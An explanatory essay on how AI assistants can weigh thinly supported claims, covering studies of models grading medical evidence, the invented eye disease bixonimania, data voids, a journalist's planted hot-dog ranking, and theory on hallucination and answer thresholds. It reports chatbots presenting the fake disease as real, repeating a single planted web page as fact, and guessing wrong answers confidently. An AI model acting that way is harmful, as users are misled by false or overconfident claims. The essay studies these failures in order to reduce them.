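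Language models have tended to draw firmer conclusions from weak studies than expert reviewers do. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, as abstracts or full papers, and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment. The models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

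The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. No model reached 60% on questions that rested on a single study, so having fewer papers to combine didn't solve the problem.

All 24 models got one of those single-study questions wrong. The question was whether daily testing of school contacts, instead of ten days' isolation, changed the rate of positive COVID-19 tests. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a ratio of 0.96 with an interval of 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. Those figures also covered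 only symptomatic infections, while the question was about all infections. Applying GRADE's questions about imprecision and indirectness would have revealed both problems.

Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt that asked models to describe each study's design and population and give it an evidence grade. It didn't make the models more sceptical of weak evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. But the prompt was a poor test of GRADE, because its grades came from a table that mainly ranked types of study, and the models then had to answer from their own summaries instead of the original papers.

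MedEvidence also can't show whether models distinguish weak support from strong. It counts "may reduce" and "reduces" as the same answer, and leaves out conclusions where reviewers found an effect but were very uncertain about it. A model that said without qualification that the migraine supplement works could get full marks.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (June 2026) tested 22 openly available models on short medical claims, each assigned one of four grades of evidence strength. For each model, he trained a simple statistical classifier to predict a claim's grade from the model's internal activity as it read the claim. The classifiers had a median AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The models did no better than chance when they had to state the grades themselves.

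These results don't establish that models can recognize how strong the evidence is but fail to report it. The classifiers learned from thousands of graded examples, while the models had to state a grade without any such training. The classifiers relied largely on wording, and what they learned didn't carry over to other topics or grading systems. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and Tayebi Arasteh graded the trials by ranking their risk-of-bias scores against each other. A sentence that reports a trial's result may contain little information about how well the researchers ran the trial, so even an expert might struggle to guess the grade from it.

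The classifiers could still help flag weakly supported claims for a person to check, a task on which their AUC was 0.69. But a model's grade deserves little trust if the model has seen only the claim.

Newer models have since replaced most of those in both studies, so the scores don't show how well current assistants grade evidence. The older models' mistakes still suggest that it is safer for an assistant to open the trial report, answer GRADE's five questions one at a time, and note the figure or passage behind each answer. For the migraine trial, it would write down "60 people" and "0.2 to 3.8 days" before choosing a grade, so that the user can check both.

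## Judging whether a little-documented thing exists

Replication rates and GRADE help an assistant judge claims about things that certainly exist, such as migraine. But a user may ask about a disease, person, village, product or event that appears in only a few documents and that someone could have made up. The assistant then has to estimate whether the thing exists before describing it.

### Bixonimania

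In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids. She wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into chatbots. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a feature in *Nature*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints.

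The preprints are full of signs that they are fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, has a name that means roughly "lying loser" and works at a university that doesn't exist. The results section of the April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), includes the remark that "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in "made-up individuals" and a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range for green to red light.

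In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Perplexity, a search assistant, told one user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disease, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses. The made-up rate in the April preprint was 1 in 90,000, which works out to about 90,000 people in a world of 8.1 billion.

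Chatbots gave some of these answers when asked about the disease by name and others when given a description of discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI* that the chatbots first suggested common explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and offered bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. People whose symptoms seemed to have no other explanation were therefore the most likely to hear about it.

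She attributes the answers to training data. But they appeared within weeks of the first blog post and before the May preprint, which is probably too soon for most models to have learned the word in training. Web search is a likelier explanation for at least some of them. If so, an assistant can search for documents before answering, as it should, and still be misled by them.

Two years later, ChatGPT was still inconsistent. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 it called bixonimania probably "made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific", then a few days later called it real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. After *Nature* published its feature in April 2026, several assistants began to give correct answers. This is little evidence of better judgment, because many web pages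 now explain the hoax. A fair test of a newer model would need an invented disease that nobody has exposed.

### A copy that looked like confirmation

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 hospital patients with dark circles around their eyes, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024. It described bixonimania in one sentence as an "emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the hoax.

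A search for bixonimania, an invented disease, could now turn up a journal article by Banchhor and colleagues with real patients in it, but they diagnosed nobody with bixonimania. The skin colours they recorded were browns and bluish greys, not the pink that defines the disease. They did find that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens, but this link doesn't show that a separate disease exists.

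By the end of 2024, there were five documents about bixonimania, the same number as for the migraine supplement. But none of them can be traced to an observation, so bixonimania has no independent sources.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal article made chatbots more confident about the disease, though she gives no before-and-after comparison. Speaking to the fact-checking network SEE Check, she guessed that the article's authors had asked an AI tool for rare conditions and hadn't read the paper it suggested. Later researchers might have cited the journal article instead of the preprints. Anyone checking their papers would then have had to follow the references back two steps to reach the hoax.

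A check for retractions would have found nothing until 30 March 2026, when the journal retracted the article, 16 months after publication. The journal's reason was three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and the authors disagreed with the decision (retraction notice, 2026). The preprint server withdrew the May preprint on 10 April 2026, after nearly two years, and relabelled it *Withdrawn: Bixonimania*.

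Reading either preprint in full would have exposed the hoax, but reading only the abstracts might not have, because neither includes the admission that the study is invented. And a hoaxer who wanted to deceive people would leave out the jokes. A real patient would normally have left medical records, but in 2025 Retraction Watch reported that a journal had retracted a case report about a young man with "ectopia cordis interna", a supposed heart abnormality, because the authors couldn't provide the necessary documentation.

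### What other traces should there be?

An assistant can apply the same reasoning to anything whose existence is in doubt. It asks what other traces the thing should have left if it were real, and then looks for them.

| Claimed thing | Traces to expect if it is real | Innocent reasons for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | An entry in a disease classification, case reports from other hospitals, a patient group | Doctors first described it last year, or it affects one family |
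| Person | Official records, an employer's website, mentions by colleagues | The person is private, or lived before records went online |
| Village | A map, a satellite image, a census entry | It has changed its name, or its name has several spellings |
| Product | A manufacturer's page, shop listings, a safety registration | Sales ended before the web existed |
| Public event | An organiser, participants' accounts, local news coverage | It was small, or the coverage is in another language |

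A missing trace matters only if a real thing would probably have left one. Its Bayes factor is the probability of finding no trace if the thing is real, divided by the probability of finding no trace if the thing is invented.

Suppose an assistant reads a few papers about a disease and thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that it exists. The assistant then finds no entry for the disease in any disease classification or textbook. Suppose the chance of finding no entry is 5% if the disease is real and 98% if it is invented. The odds become 9 × 0.05 / 0.98 ≈ 0.46 to 1, so the probability drops from 90% to about 31%. These numbers, and those in the table below, are illustrative.

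| Claimed thing | What the assistant fails to find | Chance of the gap if real | Chance if invented | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease with a few years of papers | An entry in a classification or textbook | 5% | 98% | 31% |
| Disease first described this year | An entry in a classification or textbook | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Small village | A news story, encyclopedia article or official website | 60% | 98% | 85% |

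The starting probability also matters. If the assistant had started with a 50% probability that each existed, the same gaps would have lowered it to 5% for the disease with a few years of papers and to 38% for the village.

A hoax can include an explanation for why so little evidence of it exists. The preprints that described bixonimania this year call it new, very rare and easy to mistake for conjunctivitis, so a reader wouldn't expect to find it in a textbook. An assistant should then check for things that would exist even if the disease were new. The university that supposedly ran the research should have a website, and its city should be on a map. The authors should probably have published something else. Failing these checks wouldn't prove that the disease was invented, but it would discredit the papers, which were the only evidence for it.

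An assistant can also check the references. The May preprint cites three articles with "bixonimania" in their titles, each with a journal, volume and page numbers. Two are dated 2023, but Osmanovic Thunström's team didn't start circulating the name until 2024, so no article about it could have appeared the year before. The April preprint cites a "Bixonimania Research Foundation" whose address leads to a blogging site and whose entry is labeled "Fictional Reference". An assistant that looked up each reference would have found that the apparent support from other teams was part of the hoax.

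A gap is also weaker evidence if the assistant's search could have missed the trace. Suppose the search finds an existing textbook entry only 80% of the time. It would then find nothing for 24% of real diseases (the 5% with no entry, plus a fifth of the other 95%) and about 98% of invented ones. The probability that the disease is real would drop from 90% to 69%, instead of to 31%. An assistant that has checked only one website should therefore be slow to conclude that a disease isn't in any textbook.

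Missing traces tend to occur together, so an assistant can't treat each one as independent evidence. A disease that is absent from textbooks is unlikely to have a patient group, even if it is real. Suppose 30% of all real diseases lack a patient group, but 90% of real diseases without a textbook entry lack one, as do 99% of invented diseases. If the missing textbook entry has already lowered the probability that a disease is real to 31%, the missing patient group should lower it only to 29%. Using the 30% figure instead of the 90% figure would wrongly lower it to 12%.

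Finding an expected trace can settle the question. With the first row's figures, a real disease has a 95% chance of appearing in a textbook and an invented one has a 2% chance, so finding an entry would raise the probability that the disease is real from 90% to 99.8%. That assumes the entry is based on evidence independent of the preprint. The assistant also has to read the entry, because it may describe the disease as fake, as Wikipedia's page on bixonimania does.

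The same test can help with the migraine trial. If the article names a hospital and gives a registration number, the assistant can check whether the hospital exists and whether the register describes the same trial. A missing registration would be more suspicious for a trial that began in 2024 than for one from 1984, when registration was rare.

### Obscure things that are real

Many real things have only one good record. A hamlet may appear online only in a census, and a parish register may be the only record of a minor official. In the village example, 85% of the places with missing traces are real, so an assistant that dismissed them all as inventions would be wrong about most of them.

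The quality of the record matters more than the number of web pages that mention the thing. A census entry comes from officials who set out to count every household, so it is good evidence of a village even if nobody has written about the place since. A blog post that mentions the village in passing is weaker evidence, because its author may have misspelled the name or confused two places.

A formal publication doesn't always prove that a species exists. In 1969, an Austrian entomologist published a description of two fleas from Nepal under a false name, and a specialist at London's Natural History Museum exposed them as fictitious in 1972. Many real insects are known from a single description, but that description should normally be backed by a specimen in a collection, so a reader could have asked which museum held the fleas.

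Things can also seem obscure because of the language people use to write about them. *Into the Void* (2025) examines health information in languages with little text on the web. It cites earlier research in which searches for natural cures returned few high-quality pages, despite high demand from African users. An English-language search that finds nothing about a remedy from a community that speaks one of these languages is weak evidence that the remedy doesn't exist. The assistant should try local names and spellings before it treats the lack of results as informative.

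A strange name is also poor evidence that something doesn't exist. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes an event where four speakers presented their work and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers got the most votes. One was an astrophysicist who works in galactic archaeology, which uses old stars to study the Milky Way's history. An audience member thought the field had "too cool a name to exist". The vote can't show how often people make this mistake, because there were only four speakers and the organisers had chosen them to seem outlandish. But anyone could have looked up galactic archaeology and found other researchers working in it.

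### Data voids

A *data void* is a search term for which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic" (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018, *Data Voids*). The paper compares basketball, which has an enormous number of pages, with underwater basket weaving, which has few. A new page about basketball competes with all the others, but a new page about an obscure subject may be the first thing a searcher sees.

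An invented name creates a data void that contains only what its inventor writes. Before Osmanovic Thunström made up bixonimania, no doctor had any reason to publish a page saying it wasn't real. Every early page therefore described the disease as real, and their agreement was not evidence that it existed. In a later version of their report, Golebiewski and boyd urge search engines and publishers to find risky voids and fill them with good information. That can work for a neglected topic, but nobody can prepare a page about a word that a hoaxer hasn't invented yet.

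Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes groups that filled data voids by building a whole network of material around new terms instead of sending readers to one website. An assistant looking for traces of the thing would find plenty, so it has to check where each one came from, as it would with copies of a news story.

Google sometimes shows a warning banner when search results are low in quality, low in relevance or changing quickly. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines these banners using 1.4 million search queries shared on social media. Even without a banner, a user who sees three odd-looking links may become suspicious. An assistant that turns those links into a fluent paragraph removes that clue unless it mentions how little it found.

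In 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how assistants handle a data void. He published one page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat and put him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recounts that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude was not repeating it, but Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page.

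Experiments with false claims about invented people had already shown that some models accept such claims from a single report. Germain's test found the same behaviour in public products, using a claim that was easy to check. An international contest should have had an organiser, a venue, other contestants and probably a story in a local paper, but the only evidence for this one was a page by the supposed winner.

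Exposing a false claim can also give assistants more pages that repeat it. A reporter at Business Insider tried and failed to displace Germain with a page of her own. Germain suspects that his claim had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the article explained that it was false. One failed attempt can't establish the reason, but there was a similar case earlier. After Google's AI summaries became notorious in 2024 for suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient, Fortune (2024) described a later summary that gave the same advice and cited a news article about the original mistake. An assistant therefore needs to check whether a page makes a claim or reports that someone else made it up.

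When Gizmodo repeated the hot dog question later, Google's summary was that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page. By then, it could also draw on articles that explained the hoax. On the first day it had only the page, so the best available answer was that the claim appeared on one website and nothing else supported it.

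## Deciding whether to answer, look further or abstain

Once an assistant has estimated how likely a claim is and how much evidence supports it, it can answer, search further or abstain. The choice is hardest when it can't search, because it can't check whether it remembers the claim correctly from its training.

### Claims that a model only remembers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied how often a *base model* gets *arbitrary facts* wrong. A base model is a language model that has finished only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a large collection of text. An arbitrary fact is one that a reader couldn't work out from any rule or pattern, such as a stranger's birthday.

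"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The singleton rate is a share of all mentions, not of all people. Suppose the training text has ten sentences that state a birthday. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different obscure chemist. The chemists' two sentences are *singletons*, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though the chemists are half of the people mentioned.

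The share of singletons can be used to estimate how likely it is that the training text lacks the next birthday somebody asks about. This method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we remove one of the ten sentences at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the other nine don't give that person's birthday, because this happens only when the removed sentence is a singleton. The next birthday somebody asks about is in nearly the same position, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the training text never gave it. In that case, a model that names a date anyway is guessing among 365 and will almost always be wrong.

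The errors therefore come mainly from facts the model never saw. The model could memorize every singleton and still have an error rate of about 20%. A high singleton rate is a reason for caution about the whole subject. If most small supplement trials appear in only one training document, a question about a small supplement trial may well concern one the model has never read about, and a base model will tend to give a plausible figure.

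The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's output departs from the frequencies in its training text. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract only 2 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of 18% minus δ. With a million examples, they subtract about 12 points.

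The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, each fact has only one wording, the answers are random and unrelated, and users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. A trial's result is also only partly arbitrary. A model that has learned about many supplements could tell that a benefit of 20 days a month is implausible, but couldn't work out that the figure was 2 rather than 1.4.

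*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, gives no such floor for facts that usually appear several times. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs, their institutions' websites and several indexes, so invented references probably have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity. A model might well remember the title of the migraine paper but have seen the number of dropouts only once or never.

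Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, trace the errors to a simpler property, how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. If the model can't tell which of those statements are true, some will very probably be false, and more training data alone won't prevent this. Their framework counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training text can produce, so a model that accurately repeated the preprints on bixonimania would not be hallucinating.

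An assistant has to allow for both a faulty memory and a faulty source. Suppose it is 70% sure that it remembers a trial in which the migraine supplement worked. The middle of the earlier estimates gives the supplement about a 45% chance of working if that trial exists and 15% if it doesn't. The overall probability that the supplement works is then 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 15% = 36%.

### Repetition in the training text

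Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. The models' output also matched the true frequencies less closely as facts seen only once became more common, so an error rate below the share of such facts is consistent with the theorem.

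They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced the rate of false statements by about 40%. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, produce more false statements. Repetition at the start of training reduced the rate in those two models by 8% to 10%.

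Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and produces facts it has barely learned less often. This could reduce errors in these experiments because every training fact was true.

The experiments don't show how strongly a model believes a claim that many documents repeat, or what happens when the claim is false. Presumably the same mechanism would also make a model repeat a false claim more often. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, but rewritten press releases can remain, so a model's easy recall of the migraine result isn't a sign that several teams found it.

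### How a model can escape the floor

The floor on errors applies only to base models whose δ is small. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that could avoid such errors altogether by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, doing well-formed sums with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

Such a system has a large δ because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. This makes it miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, which compares a model's output with the frequencies in natural text. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Training a model to abstain therefore doesn't require making its stated confidence inaccurate.

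Models keep guessing after later training partly because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it. The tenth gave partial credit at most. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

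### A threshold for answering

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring rules that make abstaining worthwhile. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the assistant's confidence is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The assistant should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain.

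| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At 60% confidence, the assistant should answer if t is 0.5 and abstain if t is 0.75. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

An assistant can sometimes reach the confidence threshold by making a less specific claim. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. Similarly, an assistant might be 90% sure that a small trial found some benefit from the supplement, but only 60% sure that the benefit was 2 days. If t is 0.75, it should mention the benefit and leave out the number.

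### When a search is worth its cost

Searching takes time and sometimes money, so it is worthwhile only if it might improve the answer enough. Let V be the score the assistant expects without searching, and s the chance that a search finds an answer it can be sure of. If a failed search leaves the expected score at V, searching raises the expected score by s × (1 − V).

If t is 0.75 and the assistant is 60% confident, it would abstain without searching, so V is 0. A search with an even chance of settling the question would add 0.5 points. If the assistant were 98% confident, V would be 0.92 and the same search would add only 0.04 points.

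When evidence is thin, a search seldom gives certainty, but it can move the probability across the threshold. Suppose the assistant has read the migraine trial and gives the supplement a 45% chance of working. If the threshold t is 0.75, it can't say that the supplement works or that it doesn't. It estimates a 20% chance that a trial register lists a larger completed trial with 80% power and published results.

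If that trial exists, it has a 39% chance of finding a benefit, which would raise the probability that the supplement works to 93%. If it doesn't find one, the probability would drop to 15%, and the assistant could say with 85% confidence that the supplement doesn't work. The average score across these two outcomes is 0.53. The assistant has only a 20% chance of finding such a trial, so the search is worth about 0.11 points, or a ninth of the score for a right answer. For most users, that easily justifies a few seconds' wait. Another search of news sites would probably turn up more reports of the first trial and be worth almost nothing.

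This partly answers Keynes's question about when to stop gathering evidence. An assistant should stop when the next search is unlikely to add enough to justify the time and effort. But it has to guess the 20% figure, and it may have little to base that guess on. Delay can also cause harm. If a user may have taken an overdose, the assistant should tell them to call emergency services before it looks anything up.

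An assistant may still need to abstain after searching. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search fails, scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. A search can also seem to support a claim when it has found only pages that a hoaxer wrote, as happened with bixonimania.

### Stakes, reversibility and purpose

The right threshold depends on what an error would cost. If a right answer gains the user G compared with no answer, and a wrong one loses them L, then

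t = L / (L + G)

An error that does as much harm as a right answer does good gives a threshold of 50%. The ratios below are illustrative.

| Request | Loss from an error, compared with the gain from a right answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a researcher to test | One ninth as large | 10% |
| An answer in a friendly quiz | Equal | 50% |
| A case to cite in court | 19 times as large | 95% |
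| A medicine dose for a child | 99 times as large | 99% |

Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 because their legal research included invented cases they had believed were real.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a benchmark's penalties on real harms, because harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. They recommend stating a confidence threshold in the instructions instead, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. An assistant in conversation often knows more about who is asking and why. A novelist who wants a plausible supplement for a character and a patient who wants to replace a prescription may ask the same question, but the assistant should use a much higher threshold for the patient.

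An error also does less harm if the user can notice and undo it. Someone who tries a safe supplement for two months while keeping a headache diary can see whether it helps and stop if it doesn't. But a user who stops taking an effective medicine may have weeks of migraines before noticing the mistake, and harm to a pregnancy may be permanent.

When a decision is hard to reverse, the amount of evidence matters as well as the probability. Suppose two treatments each have a 50% chance of working, one based on a single small trial and the other on thirty trials with mixed results. Results from a large trial of each are due next year. The first estimate could easily move to 90% or 15%, while the second will probably stay close to 50%. A patient considering irreversible surgery therefore has more reason to wait in the first case.

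An assistant needs more support to act on a thinly supported claim than to report it. After reading the migraine paper, it can be nearly certain that "one trial of 60 people reported 2 fewer migraine days a month" is accurate. But the claim that the supplement works has only a 45% chance of being true. If the assistant must be at least 75% confident in a statement to make it, it can say what the trial reported but not that the supplement works.

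Before recommending or taking an action, the assistant also has to consider side effects, costs and alternatives. A 45% chance of a benefit may be enough for a patient to try a cheap, safe supplement, but it is a poor reason to cancel a prescription.

Many assistants can now act as agents, for example by placing orders or editing files. If an agent adds "supplement prevents migraine" to a patient's record, the patient can't weigh the evidence first, and a doctor who reads the record later may not learn that the claim rests on one trial. The agent should get the user's approval before taking a step like this, and record where the claim came from.

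### Developers' norms and models' behaviour

In their published rules, developers ask for honesty about uncertainty but leave the confidence threshold for answering largely to judgment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking puts abstaining above being wrong but doesn't specify how much worse an error is, so it is compatible with a threshold of 10% or 99%.

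Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The low rates in this table come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood at the start of November 2026, and the two high ones from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

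| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test, so there were relatively few questions on which it could guess wrongly. Its 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong.

Whether Gemini 4 Carbon or Anthropic's slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 looks better depends on the threshold. Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers from right ones to get a net score, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Carbon had a higher net score of 54, which, together with its guessing rate of 11%, implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

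| Scoring rule | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (t = 0) | 68 | 59 |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 2 | 45 |

The last row assumes that neither model would change its answers if errors were penalized more heavily. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is a much better choice for a user who needs to avoid mistakes. However, only selected users could get Carbon when it came out in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

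A model can guess less without losing knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. These figures aren't comparable with the later 59%, because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

AA-Omniscience consists of questions with known answers, so it doesn't test whether a model recognizes thin evidence. A model with a guessing rate of 4% might still recall the migraine result correctly and present it as established. Developers can also train models to recognize when the evidence they are given is insufficient.

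### Leads that abstaining would withhold

A strict evidence threshold could keep useful information from people. A patient with a rare disease may have only three case reports to consult, and a researcher may be looking specifically for unreplicated findings.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) give this concern some support in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They argue that new discoveries, like hallucinations, must come from statements outside the training data. If each of a model's untested candidate statements has a 50% chance of being true, the model should produce on average one false statement for every discovery, or nine if the chance is 10%.

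Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA with particular effects, then checked the proposals against results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data contained more singletons made more discoveries. The experiments varied the training data and didn't test abstaining, but they show that some true and useful claims lie outside a model's training data.

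A threshold of 10% may suit researchers because they can test such candidates and discard the false ones. Most patients can't do that, but they can still use a claim with little evidence behind it if the assistant tells them how little there is. For example, the assistant could say, "One trial of 60 people found a benefit, and I found no replication." This tells the patient about the possible benefit without asserting that the supplement works.

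Even with this solution, some users will remember "two fewer days" and forget "60 people". The solution also works less well for a claim that the assistant only remembers, because the assistant may have misremembered it. Naming a half-remembered disease to someone with unexplained symptoms could lead them to pursue one that doesn't exist. If the assistant can't search, it should leave out details that it can't confirm and suggest where the user could check, such as a trial register or a specialist clinic.

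## Wording the answer

An answer about a thinly supported claim should state how likely the claim is and what it rests on. Readers can use the likelihood to make a decision now. If they also know the basis, they can judge how easily later research could change the likelihood, and they can correct it themselves. Suppose an assistant gives the migraine supplement a 45% chance of working, and a neurologist who knows similar compounds thinks it started from too low a prior. If the answer mentions the single trial of 60 people, she can combine that result with her own prior, which she couldn't do with "45%" alone because she wouldn't know how much of it came from the trial.

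### Three systems for stating uncertainty

Reviewers who use GRADE can turn each rating into a standard sentence. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, take the verb from the size of the effect and the qualifier from the certainty of the evidence:

| GRADE certainty | Wording for the migraine supplement |
|---|---|
| High | The supplement reduces migraine days |
| Moderate | The supplement probably (or likely) reduces migraine days |
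| Low | The supplement may reduce migraine days, or the evidence suggests that it does |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the supplement's effect on migraine days |

The migraine trial has a low rating, so the answer describes its result with "may". Santesso and colleagues use the same word in a made-up example with similar figures, in which one flu drug shortens symptoms by 2 days more than another (interval 0.5 to 3.6 days, low certainty).

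An assistant should describe the size of an effect using the best estimate alone, because the width of the interval has already lowered the certainty rating. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and 1 point matters to patients. If the certainty is low, the assistant should write that the treatment "may" improve quality of life. It would be wrong to write that the treatment "has no effect" because the result is "not statistically significant".

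Santesso and colleagues tested their wording on 110 people, most of them specialists in review methods. Some complained that "may" could equally mean "may not". In one low-certainty example, 57% found "suggests" unacceptable, but it stayed in the final list as an alternative to "may".

None of these sentences includes the number of studies. The single large trial of one-dose cholera vaccine had a high rating, so GRADE's wording is that the vaccine "reduces" cholera, the same wording it would use after thirty trials. The wording may be fair, but a reader can't tell from it that nobody has replicated the result.

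The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, describes the evidence separately from the likelihood. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors can combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, which aren't probabilities. Likelihood has its own scale, which authors should normally use only when their confidence is high or very high.

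The IPCC has no specific rule for a single source. One small trial would presumably count as limited evidence, but its agreement is hard to rate because there are no other studies to compare it with. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors report only those two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell them not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

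US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), which requires them to state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because some readers will take "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is almost impossible.

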